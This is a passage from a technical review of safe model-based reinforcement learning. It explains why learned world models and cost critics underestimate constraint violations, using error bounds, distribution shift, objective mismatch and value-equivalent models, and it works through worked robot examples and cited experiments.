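This bound requires only average errors along the real trajectory, not the worst error over all states and actions. Even so, it was uninformative in a test on a simulated robot. The cost predictor's estimated bias was at most 0.004 per step, which adds only about 0.05 to the margin, but there was no useful limit on $\varepsilon_P$. A standard inequality converts the Kullback–Leibler divergence calculated from the recorded data into a limit on total variation, but that limit was above 1, which total variation can never exceed. The divergence would be positive even for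 a perfect model, because it compares a prediction with an estimate that has already used the next observation.

The margin also becomes useless at a fairly small error. Over 14 steps, no model's cost estimate can be off by more than $13.1\,c_{\max}$, and the margin's transition term alone exceeds that once $\varepsilon_P$ is above 0.16.

The transition error is harder to control for a team of agents. Shmueli and Shperberg show that the team's error is at most the sum of each agent's error plus a term for correlations between the agents. Suppose two approaching robots always swerve into the same lane and collide, and each lane is equally likely. A model that predicts each robot separately can get both robots' lane probabilities right and still predict only a 50% chance of collision.

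### Adjusting the limit from measured cost

Shmueli and Shperberg could not calculate a margin, so they use the cost measured in real episodes to set the Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight on cost. If they used imagined cost instead, training would settle where the imagined cost meets the limit, and the real cost would differ from the limit by the model's full error in predicting cost. In their tests, the model usually underestimated cost, which would put the real cost above the limit. With measured cost, training can settle only where the real constraint holds, although it may not settle at all.

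This approach has its own bound, which does not involve model error. Each unit of cost above the budget raises the multiplier by a fixed amount, so if the multiplier has risen only slightly, the total excess must be small. In the StarCraft experiments, the multiplier rises by 0.00004 for each unit of excess cost in an episode. If it rises by 0.5 over 10,000 episodes, the average measured cost exceeds the budget by at most 1.25. The bound limits the long-run average excess but not the number of episodes over budget, and the agents incur the excess cost in the real environment. The method can also fail if the cost predictor misses an unsafe action. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a case where the multiplier grows forever while the policy stays unsafe.

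### How far ahead a planner can look

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses Lobel and Parr's bound to find a planning horizon at which serious ranking errors cannot occur. Call a disagreement serious if the true dynamics prefer one policy by more than $\tau$ and the model prefers the other by more than $\tau$. The real and imagined value of each policy differ by at most the tight bound, so a serious disagreement is impossible if that bound is no larger than $\tau$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation of at most $\varepsilon$, solving for the effective horizon gives

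$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\tau)+\sqrt{(1-\tau)^2+4\tau/\varepsilon}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\tau=1$, the longest safe horizon is 11, which corresponds to $\gamma\approx0.91$. Making the model ten times as accurate extends this horizon only to about 33. An effective horizon of 100 would require a total variation of about 0.0001.

The paper compares the bound with the actual disagreement in small examples at $\gamma=0.9$. For two very inaccurate models, the largest disagreements were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bound allowed 8.79 and 8.52. A third model ranked the example's policies correctly, but the bound still allowed a disagreement of 5.58.

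The theorem is about ranking policies, and a correct ranking does not keep a policy within budget, as the earlier example of the model that halved every cost shows. A planner could still use the underlying bound on the gap between imagined and real cost. In the case with a horizon of 11, that bound is 1, so with a budget of 3 the planner would accept only policies with an imagined cost of at most 2.

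### What the bounds are good for

The bounds are more reliable for judging how error changes with data and horizon than for estimating its size. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with the problem of deciding when to replace an ageing engine. As the number of observations per state and action rose from 25 to 5,000, the average error in predicted value fell from 0.50 to 0.036, and the simulation-lemma bound fell from 14.0 to 1.02. The bound therefore shrank in proportion to the error but was about 28 times too large at both ends. The learned model led to the best policy in all 200 repetitions, so the error in predicted value did not affect the decision.

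Engineers can use this kind of scaling to compare designs. At a one-step error of 0.001, shortening the effective horizon from 100 steps to 10 cuts the margin from 9.9 to 0.09, but the planner then gives little weight to hazards more than a few dozen steps away.

In environments small enough to count every transition, similar reasoning can support a guarantee. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses an algorithm that uses deliberately high cost estimates while it learns the dynamics, and proves that the algorithm can stay within its budget in every episode, including during learning. This caution reduces reward, and the paper's upper limit on the loss is inversely proportional to the difference between the budget and the cost of a baseline policy known to be safe. With a budget of 25, the limit is ten times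 as large for a baseline cost of 24 as for one of 15.

The bound on lost reward also grows in proportion to the number of states. A robot described by six variables with ten possible values each has a million states, and a camera image has far more. Engineers rarely have an error bound that holds everywhere for a neural world model at that scale, so a small margin calculated from test data is not a guarantee. They still need to measure the policy's real cost, starting under conditions where exceeding the budget would do little harm.

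## How a new policy leaves the data the model was trained on

The recordings used to train a dynamics model come from an earlier policy, such as a human operator steering the delivery robot. An engineer uses the model to find a better policy, which behaves differently and so reaches states that are rare or absent in the recordings. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) gives the example of a helicopter model fitted to flights near the desired path, which produces a controller that strays from the path into regions where the model is poor.

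Tests on held-out data, the recordings that engineers kept out of training, don't reveal the problem because those trips also cover only the places where the operator drove. Researchers call the mismatch distribution shift, although nothing in the corridor has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a problem of data coverage and separates it from a change in the environment, such as a newly waxed floor, which could make the model wrong even about familiar routes.

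### How an error of 1% becomes 50%

Suppose 1% of the recorded steps were in the narrow gap beside the pillar. The model predicts perfectly outside the gap, but inside it the model assigns zero probability to what actually happens. Its average error on the recordings, measured by total variation, is 1%, and would be about the same on a held-out sample. Under a new policy that spends half its time in the gap, the model's average error is 50%.

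The error grows by a factor of 50 because the policy spends 50% of its time in a region that supplied 1% of the data. This factor is a coverage ratio. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the share of the data with state $s$ and action $a$, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends there in reality, and $e(s,a)$ the model's error. Then

$$c_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[e]\;\le\;c_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[e].$$

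The inequality holds because the policy encounters each error at most $c_\pi$ times as often as it occurs in the data. If the policy takes an action that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite, and the average error on the data places no limit on the average error under the policy.

The proof of the simulation lemma compares predictions only at states that the real system reaches, so the average error at those states is enough to bound the cost. With an average error of $\varepsilon_\nu$ on the data,

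$$|C(\pi,f^*)-C(\pi,\hat f)|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,c_\pi\,\varepsilon_\nu .$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ and $c_{\max}=1$, a policy that visits the same states as the data needs a margin of 0.9, while the policy that favours the gap needs a margin of 45, even though its total cost cannot exceed 10.

Ross and Bagnell use coverage ratios to analyse the simplest procedure, which fits a model once and optimizes a policy in it. They minimize cost instead of keeping it under a budget. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model and $\pi'$ is any other policy, their bound is equivalent to

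$$C(\hat\pi,f^*)\;\le\;C(\pi',f^*)+\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'})\,\varepsilon_\nu .$$

The ratio for $\pi'$ is unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a policy that operates mostly where there are no data. The ratio for $\hat\pi$ is unknown until after the optimization. Ross and Bagnell expect it to be bad, because optimization favours regions where the model has little data and underestimates the cost.

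Collecting data evenly over all states and actions would limit the ratio to the number of state-action pairs. For a robot with a million states and ten actions, that limit is ten million.

### A bound based on the change in policy

An engineer can't calculate the coverage ratio without knowing where the new policy goes in reality. It is easier to compare how the old and new policies choose actions, at least if the old policy was a program. Luo and colleagues give a bound of this kind for reward, which carries over to cost as

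$$|C(\pi,f^*)-C(\pi,\hat f)|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\gamma\sqrt{\varepsilon_m}+2\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}\Big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_m$ is the average KL divergence between the true and predicted next states on the data, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' actions in any state.

One way to understand the bound is to go from the new policy's real cost to its imagined cost in three steps. The first step replaces the new policy with the old one in the real environment. The second keeps the old policy but replaces the real environment with the model, so the error can be measured on the data. The third replaces the old policy with the new one in the model. The bound has a factor of 2 because the policy changes twice.

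The policy term is very sensitive to changes in the policy. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $c_{\max}=1$, it stays below 1 only if $\varepsilon_\pi$ is below 0.0000125. For a robot that draws its steering commands from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this means the average command can shift by only 0.5% of a standard deviation. This is a worst case, but small differences add up. A policy that chooses a different action on 5% of steps has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps, and after that it may be in a state the old policy never reached.

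### Collecting data with the new policy

The standard correction is to refit the model on data from each new policy. Ross and Bagnell analyse a version called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In each round, about half of the new data come from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert pilot's flights.

This split keeps the current policy's coverage ratio at 2 or less, measured against the data from its own round. In the gap example, the operator's trips supply the exploration data, so 25.5% of the new steps are in the gap and the ratio falls from 50 to just under 2. A model that was still wrong there would have an average error of 25.5% on the new data, which is large enough to affect the fit.

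Each refit also produces a new policy, which may visit different states. Ross and Bagnell therefore score each model on the data its own policy collects, before training on that data. They require a "no-regret" learning method, whose average score over many rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If one model of the chosen type would fit all the collected data well, the learned models must, on average, predict well in the states their own policies visit.

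The bound then no longer includes the ratio for $\hat\pi$. Either the procedure finds a good policy, or no model of the chosen type fits the collected data. A model fitted only once can have a low training error and still lead to a bad policy.

Ross and Bagnell compared DAgger with fitting the model once on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables. In both hovering tests, fitting once worked well with only one of three exploration sources. Given enough rounds, DAgger worked with all three, using the same amount of data. An older method that used the expert only in the first round improved at first but then stalled, which they attribute to the lack of further exploration data.

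The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one drawn from it at random, but does not bound the cost of each policy along the way. During training for the hovering tests, Ross and Bagnell ended a flight when the helicopter strayed too far from hovering. This is harmless in a simulator, but a pilot would have to recover a real helicopter.

### Weighting the data towards the current policy

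After many rounds, the latest policy has supplied only a small part of the training data. Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Live in the Moment*, using simulated robots and model-based policy optimization, a method that trains the policy on short model rollouts. Each policy acted for 250 steps, so after 100,000 steps the latest one had supplied about 0.25% of the data. The model's one-step error was higher on 1,000 new steps from the current policy than on data from all past policies.

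They then gave more weight to data from past policies whose actions resembled the current policy's, and the most weight to the current policy's own data. To check whether the original model simply needed more training, they also trained it until it stopped improving. The table gives the error for the current policy on a simulated walking robot, averaged over eight runs.

| Steps in the environment | Ordinary training | Trained until it stopped improving | Weighted data |
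|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 60,000 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 80,000 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that insufficient training is not the main cause of the error. Their figures support this, though longer training helped more than they suggest, cutting the error by 44% at 80,000 steps. On a second robot, weighting reduced the error by 35% to 47% compared with ordinary training.

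Too much weight on the current policy made performance worse because the model then learned the dynamics too locally. The researchers gave the current policy a weight of 2% and advise against going above 10%.

The experiments measured prediction error and reward, but not safety. Early, clumsy policies probably cause most of the collisions in the data, so a method that favours the current, more skilled policy could make the model less accurate about collisions. The researchers didn't test this, but they warn that their model may generalize less well.

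### Correction through real violations

As with the close pass, new data correct an optimistic error only after the robot has gone where the model is wrong, so the first evidence of the error may be a violation. If the robot collides at most once per trip, that route's real rate of 0.20 collisions per trip gives it an 89% chance of hitting the pillar within ten trips.

An engineer can sometimes detect a model's error before it causes a collision. If the robot's rear swings out farther than the model predicts, it does so on safe trips too, so comparing predicted and measured clearance could reveal the error. This comparison would give no warning if the model had missed a rare event, such as a person stepping out from behind the pillar.

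Correcting the model once may not be enough. In the example of the twenty plans over budget, about three pass the check on average. If each run corrects the model only for the plan the robot tried, the robot will exceed the budget about three times before the planner rejects all twenty.

The model's pessimistic errors may never be corrected, because the robot avoids the places where they occur. It would keep rejecting the safe middle line without ever driving it.

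Engineers can reduce the harm by restricting what the robot does while it collects data. Ibarz and colleagues describe a robot that could run unattended because it practised above a bin with tilted edges and its movements were limited to the bin. Its data contain no examples of what happens outside the bin.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. Training therefore causes no violations, but it also provides no new data that could correct the model, so an optimistic error can persist until deployment. More recordings of the same policy lower the average error but provide no information about actions that this policy never takes. Many offline methods therefore penalize a policy for reaching states or taking actions outside the data.

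The problem is worse if the dataset contains few or no violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that a supervisor stops just before a collision. The last recorded state is safe, but without the supervisor the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A learning method that treats all recorded states as equally safe would miss this danger.

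Xue and colleagues use a learned dynamics model to generate the collisions missing from the data, starting from recorded states. A language model writes the cost function from a description of the hazard. The method relies on the dynamics model's predictions just outside its training data, where its accuracy is least certain. Their first guarantee assumes that an ensemble of models always includes the true next state among its predictions, which they admit is rarely true. They therefore also label states near an obstacle as unsafe, so that the model has to predict fewer steps to reach an unsafe state.

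*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) instead infers a hidden constraint from 50,000 steps of expert behaviour. On five tasks, policies trained with the inferred constraint had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those from an earlier method. The inferred constraint helps identify which states are unsafe, but it does not correct a model that wrongly predicts the robot will avoid them.

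### Models that have seen mostly successes

A model trained only on successes can learn to ignore the robot's actions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *World Models Dream of Success* for the simple case where the data contain only one action for each situation. A predictor that uses only the situation can then fit the recorded outcomes as well as one that also uses the action. The model can therefore fit the data without learning that another action would fail, though it may still learn this from similar situations.

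In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a successful lift. Xu and colleagues found the same tendency with a physical robot arm that moved cups. After they adapted a video model to the scene using only successful demonstrations, its predictions for 65 of 71 real failures looked more like success than failure, according to an automatic measure of image similarity. In a separate comparison, that measure counted 13 of 15 predictions as successes, while human raters counted 8.

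One way to repair the model is to alter successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper let go too early, then execute the altered actions and train the model on the results. In one test on new demonstrations, a model trained this way predicted success for 10 of 30 failures, compared with 27 of 30 for a model trained only on successes.

In simulation, the researchers compared 140 failures made by altering demonstrations with 140 failures from a policy's new attempts. Without either set, the model rated 79% of test failures as likely successes. That share fell to 67% with the policy's failures and 47% with the altered demonstrations, so running the current policy may not be the most efficient way to correct a model. However, the comparison favours the altered demonstrations because the researchers made the test failures in the same way. In a longer training run, the repaired model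 also rated more successful attempts as failures (38%, up from 31%).

The method requires someone to carry out the failing actions. Dropping a cup does little harm, but nobody could use the method outside a simulator to collect examples of a robot striking a person.

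## Why an accurate model can still be unsafe to optimize

Even if the recordings cover every dangerous situation, training may give those situations very little weight. An engineer usually trains a dynamics model to make the recorded transitions likely, then uses it to choose actions that earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the two goals as

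$$\text{training: }\max_\theta\sum_i\log p_\theta(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i),\qquad\text{control: }\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}}\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T}r(s_i,a_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. They call the difference objective mismatch. The training goal contains neither reward nor cost, so an error that leads to a collision counts no more than a harmless error with the same effect on likelihood.

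### A dangerous error that barely changes the loss

Suppose that in 0.1% of the recorded steps, the delivery robot squeezes past a person in a doorway. It touches the person half the time, but the model gives contact a probability of 5%. The model is perfect everywhere else. Training minimizes the log-loss, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. In the doorway, the model's log-loss exceeds that of a perfect model by

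$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.05}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.95}\approx0.83\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of log-loss for natural logarithms. Averaged over all steps, the excess is only 0.0008 nats, yet the model predicts ten times too few collisions in the doorway.

A harmless error can easily raise the loss more than a dangerous one. Suppose a second model predicts the doorway perfectly, but its position forecasts elsewhere are off by half a millimetre. If the robot's real position varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm, this error adds about 0.00125 nats to the loss. An engineer who chose the model with the lower loss would choose the one that misses the collisions.

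The first model underestimates the collision cost even of the operator's own driving. If a trip takes 100 steps, the robot squeezes past someone on about one trip in ten when the operator drives. The real cost is then 0.05 collisions per trip, which is exactly the budget, but the model predicts 0.005. A policy trained in this model could squeeze past someone on every trip and still have a predicted cost of 0.05, while its real cost would be 0.5.

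Checking the doorway steps separately would reveal the error, since about 50 in every 100 end in contact and the model predicts 5. But someone has to know which steps to check, and collecting 100 of them takes about 100,000 recorded steps. A random sample of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing none. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a similar problem in world models that a language model writes as code. Such a program can pass a check on sampled transitions if none of them involve the rule it gets wrong.

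Models that predict camera images have the same weakness. A 64-by-64 image has 4,096 pixels, and a small obstacle may cover four of them. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the obstacle differs from the floor by 0.5, leaving it out of the predicted image adds only 0.00024 to the mean squared error, about as much as making every pixel 0.016 too bright. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that judging world models mainly by image-quality scores repeats the objective mismatch. Zidan and colleagues also warn of models that favour visual fidelity over controllability.

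### Accuracy and reward in experiments

Lambert, Amos and colleagues tested whether a planner earns more reward when its model assigns higher likelihood to data. They trained 1,000 models of a pole on a cart and 2,400 of a simulated running cheetah, and used each one in a planner. They compared the planner's average reward over ten trials with the model's likelihood on three kinds of data: expert trajectories, trajectories from the planner itself, and samples from the whole range of states and actions. On expert data, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. The relationship weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on the samples from the whole range. This is partly expected, because those samples mostly measure accuracy on states and actions the planner never encounters.

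In one cart-pole test, the reward earned using probabilistic models peaked and then fell while the models' loss on held-out data was still improving.

Lambert and colleagues also searched for a small change to one cart-pole model that would lower reward without lowering likelihood. They adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The average reward over five trials fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training doesn't search for such changes, but the result shows that a model can have a good likelihood score and still lead to low reward.

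In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) repeated the comparison with a recent world model that predicts a compressed representation of the next image. They trained a released model for up to five more passes and tested it on the task of pushing a block to a goal. "Rare starts" are trials in which the block began where the training data were sparse.

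| Extra passes | Change in one-step error | Success, all starts | Success, rare starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | −32% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 3 | −38% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 5 | −40% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

After the first pass, the correlation between one-step error and success was −0.01 across fifteen saved versions of the model. Success from the rare starts could still have improved, so the lack of correlation was not just a result of the task being too easy. In a second task, moving through a doorway between two rooms, extra training cut the error by 93% without a detectable change in success.

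These tests could have missed a modest benefit. Each evaluation used 50 trajectories, too few to detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, and the fifteen versions differed in error by only about 15%. But other measures calculated from recordings have also worked less well than hoped. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) withdraws its earlier claim that one such measure could pick the versions of a world model that perform best in use.

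A theorem in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the weak correlation. It applies to a planner that picks the plan with the smallest predicted final distance from a goal. The chosen plan's real final distance exceeds that of the best plan by at most twice the largest gap between predicted and real distance among the plans considered. As with the coverage ratio, a low average error on recorded data does not limit this gap once plans lead outside the data.

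None of these experiments set a cost budget, so they are evidence about reward and task success rather than constraint violations.

### Giving relevant data more weight

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers and sorted the remedies into four groups:

- **Distribution correction** gives more weight to the data that matter for the current policy, or corrects simulated results for the model's errors.
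- **Value equivalence** requires the model to predict value correctly, but not every detail of the next state.
- **Control as inference** derives the training of the model and the policy from one probabilistic objective.
- **Differentiable planning** adjusts the model through the planner, so that the resulting actions earn more.

The survey's tables compare 20 methods and list no cost constraint for any of them.

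Lambert and colleagues tested a simple form of weighting on the cart-pole task, in which each transition's weight fell exponentially with its distance from an expert's trajectory. This improved reward when there were few training points but made results more variable when there were many. Performance also fell when the data lay too close to the expert's path, because the model then failed on small deviations from it. The method needs an expert trajectory in advance. Like weighting towards the current policy, it could also make the model less accurate about collisions, because a careful expert stays far from the pillar.

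An engineer can give some steps more weight without distorting the model's predictions, as long as the weight depends on the situation and not the outcome. If every doorway step counts ten times, whatever happened next, the best prediction is still a 50% chance of contact, and the error there adds about ten times as much to the loss. But if only the steps that end in contact count ten times, the best-fitting model predicts a 91% chance of contact.

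Wei and colleagues describe a method that weights each recorded trajectory by its return. Suppose half the recorded trips through the doorway are completed, with a return of 10, and half involve contact, with a return of 1. The weighted model then predicts contact with probability $1/(1+10)$, or about 9%, instead of 50%. The method corrects for this by reweighting simulated trajectories when it trains the policy, and a cost estimate would need the same correction.

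Giving rare situations more weight in training doesn't always help. Cheung and He raised the share of training examples with rare block positions from 27% to 44%, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They detected no improvement in predicting the block's position or in planning from rare starts.

### Models that need only predict value

A planner may not need a detailed forecast if it uses the forecast only to calculate value. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise with the Bellman operator, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state:

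$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, and $v$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. The proposed training loss adds up the differences between the learned model's results and those of the real environment.

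A small value-equivalent model can ignore irrelevant details. Grimm and colleagues prove that likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the chosen type of model includes one. They tested both approaches on moving between four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole, using models with limited capacity trained on data from random actions. Policies from value-equivalent models generally collected more reward than those from likelihood-trained models, especially under tight capacity limits. Grimm and colleagues also interpret MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, as applying this principle.

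*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that value-equivalent models can ignore parts of the environment unrelated to the task. If the task is defined by reward alone, they may ignore a hazard. Suppose a delivery robot will earn 8 more points whether or not it brushes against a person in a doorway. A model that never predicts contact still predicts the remaining reward exactly, but when the robot does touch the person, it predicts a constraint cost of 0 instead of 0.5. The model's training objective therefore has to include both the immediate cost and the estimate of remaining cost.

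Training a model on reward and cost separately is safer than training it on a combined score. Suppose the Lagrange multiplier is 2, the real remaining reward is 10 and the real remaining cost is 3. The combined score is $10-2\times3=4$. A model that predicts a reward of 8 and a cost of 2 gets the same score, $8-2\times2=4$, but underestimates the cost by a third. A model that matches both functions cannot make this error. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model that is value equivalent for two functions is also value equivalent for every weighted sum of them, so it would stay correct as the multiplier changed.

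Training a model to match cost would remove the transition term from Shmueli and Shperberg's exact formula for the gap between predicted and real cost, provided the model is value equivalent. This means that, under the policy in question, the model's transitions and the real ones give the same average remaining cost, as estimated by the model. The cost predictor's bias would remain, and the equivalence may fail once optimization changes the policy.

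Rare situations have little effect on the loss, even when it includes the error in predicted cost. In the doorway, that error is 0.45, but so few steps occur there that it adds only 0.0002 to the loss after squaring and averaging over all steps. The engineer may therefore still need to give dangerous situations extra weight.

Value-equivalent models can also be hard to inspect, because their predicted states need not resemble real ones. Wei and colleagues warn that correcting such a model's state predictions in only some states may make its value predictions less accurate.

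### Training the model and policy together

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on the same objective. Let $p$ be the real probability of a transition and $q$ the model's. For positive rewards, they prove that

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big((1-\gamma)\log r_t+\log\frac{p}{q}-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)\Big)\Big].$$

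The left side is the logarithm of the real return, and the right side is an average over imagined trajectories. The term $\log(p/q)$ penalizes the policy for relying on transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. Because $p$ is unknown, a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from imagined ones estimates the ratio, and the guarantee can fail if the classifier is wrong.

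The model that maximizes the right side is optimistic by design when the environment is random. It generates each trajectory with probability proportional to the trajectory's real probability times its return. In the doorway example, it would again predict contact only 9% of the time. In a simulated grid where the agent sometimes slips in a random direction, the learned model predicted slips towards the goal. In the learned model of the running cheetah, the robot was more likely to stay upright after tripping than it really was.

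This optimism can help an agent explore. A simplified version earned more reward than a standard method with a likelihood model on four simulated robot-hand tasks, and did about as well on three locomotion tasks. However, the simplified version leaves the classifier term out of the policy's reward because the term discouraged exploration, so the policy's imagined return is no longer a lower bound on the real return.

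A budget also requires an upper bound on cost, which a lower bound on return does not provide. Even the full method corrects the model's optimism only in the reward, so an engineer who counted imagined collisions would estimate the doorway's cost as 0.09 instead of 0.5. Multiplying the cost of each imagined trajectory by $p/q$ would correct the average, since $0.09\times5.5\approx0.5$, but only if the estimated ratio is accurate. Over long trajectories, the ratios multiply and the estimate can become very noisy.

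*Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) also recommends optimism, in this case for adapting a pretrained world model to new goals when value-based training is impossible because there is no learned reward or value function. Under a safety budget, the model must not be optimistic about cost. Wei and colleagues describe methods that instead train the model to be pessimistic outside the data.

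### The case for accuracy

A model that predicts every transition correctly gives correct results for any reward, cost or budget, so an engineer can reuse it after adding a new forbidden area. A value-equivalent model may lack the information that the new cost depends on. Wei and colleagues note that, in Bayesian theory, one-step transitions contain all the information needed to learn the model and the policy, though the best policy must account for uncertainty about the model.

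Part of the mismatch may come from models that are too small. In one comparison in the survey, a value-based method and likelihood training produced similar models when the network was large. The value-based method did better only when the researchers removed layers or added irrelevant variables.

A "sufficiently accurate" model may need an extremely small excess loss. For the average log-loss alone to guarantee that the predicted chance of contact in the doorway is within 5 percentage points of the truth, a standard inequality requires an excess below 0.000005 nats, about 1/170 of the excess in the example. An engineer can't measure the excess directly, because part of any model's loss comes from randomness in the environment, and the size of that part is unknown.

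Wei and colleagues cite research in which further gains in model accuracy improved the policy's performance less and less, and Cheung and He's results after the first pass fit this pattern. For reward, this is an argument against putting much more effort into accuracy. The argument may not hold for constraint cost, because reward can level off while the model is still wrong about collisions that are too rare to affect reward.

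## How learned cost functions underestimate danger

A controller can exceed its cost budget even if its model predicts every movement correctly, because the controller can underestimate what those movements cost. An engineer can sometimes reduce this risk by writing the cost function by hand. Jayant and Bhatnagar, in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, do this for simulated robots that must avoid hazards. Their learned model predicts the next state, and the handwritten function computes the cost of each predicted step. That cost is correct if both the function and the predicted state are correct.

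For many tasks, nobody can write a cost function by hand. A rule that detects contact with a pillar, for example, needs the distance to the pillar, which a camera doesn't measure directly. In these cases, the controller has to learn about danger from recorded violations. A cost predictor estimates the cost of a single step, and its errors are the cost bias in Shmueli and Shperberg's formula. A cost critic estimates the total cost still to come after a given state and action. A learned safety boundary labels states as safe or unsafe, usually by comparing a predicted probability of harm with a threshold.

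Suppose the delivery robot is half a metre from the pillar and moving too fast to stop. The current step has no cost, so the cost predictor should return 0. The critic should return almost 1, because a collision is certain, and the boundary should already label the state as unsafe. A hand-written cost function replaces only the cost predictor. Jayant and Bhatnagar still train a critic, so their controller can underestimate the risk of a collision several steps ahead.

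### Why the estimates tend to be low

Violations are usually rare in the data, a problem known as class imbalance. If the robot touches something on 1 in every 1,000 recorded steps, a cost predictor that always returns 0 has a mean squared error of 0.001, and a classifier that labels every state safe is right 99.9% of the time.

A network trained with squared error also predicts the average cost of states it can't tell apart. Suppose 1% of the recorded steps that look like an open passage are collisions with a glass door, and each collision has a cost of 1. The network predicts a cost of 0.01 for all of these steps, which is the correct average for the recordings. If a new policy takes the route with the glass door more often, and 20% of such steps now end in a collision, the average cost rises to 0.2, twenty times the prediction.

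A learned cost function that labels steps safe or unsafe by a probability threshold can underestimate danger even when its probabilities are accurate. With a threshold of 50%, a step with a 40% chance of contact counts as safe, but a robot that takes five such steps has a 92% chance of hitting something if the risks are independent.

A learned cost function has to return a value even for states unlike any in its training data. A decision tree divides states into regions and predicts one cost for each. If a robot never drove faster than 1 m/s in the training data, the tree predicts the same cost at 2 m/s as at 1 m/s, even if the higher speed is more dangerous. Neural networks extrapolate less predictably, but they will often predict a cost near zero if almost all the similar examples had zero cost.

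A cost critic has a further source of error because it learns partly from its own estimates. In one common form, the training target for a state and action is

$$c+\gamma\min_{a'}\hat Q_c(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the current step and $\hat Q_c(s',a')$ is the critic's estimate for action $a'$ in the next state. Because of the optimizer's curse, this minimum is too low on average, and it becomes part of the target for earlier states. If taking the minimum lowers the estimate by $\delta$ at every step, the critic's total error settles at $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 5, so a real remaining cost of 28 looks like 23 and appears to fit a budget of 25.

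Training a policy by gradient can cause the same bias without calculating a minimum, because it moves the policy towards actions with low estimated cost whenever the Lagrange multiplier is above zero. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier makes cost errors especially harmful. Reward estimates can be far off and still rank actions correctly, but training adjusts the multiplier by comparing the cost estimate with a fixed budget. If the real cost is 26, the estimate is 24 and the budget is 25, training lowers the multiplier when it should raise it.

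### Measuring the bias in cost critics

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) identifies low cost estimates from the critic as a key cause of constraint violations during training. The researchers measured this bias in two standard algorithms, one that limits how far each update can change the policy and one that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a feedback controller. For various states, they compared the critic's estimate with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost.

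Their correction, called MICE, adds an extra cost near places where the agent recently violated the constraint. The algorithm stores unsafe states from the previous round of training and compares each new state with its ten nearest neighbours in this memory. A stored state at distance $\ell$ contributes

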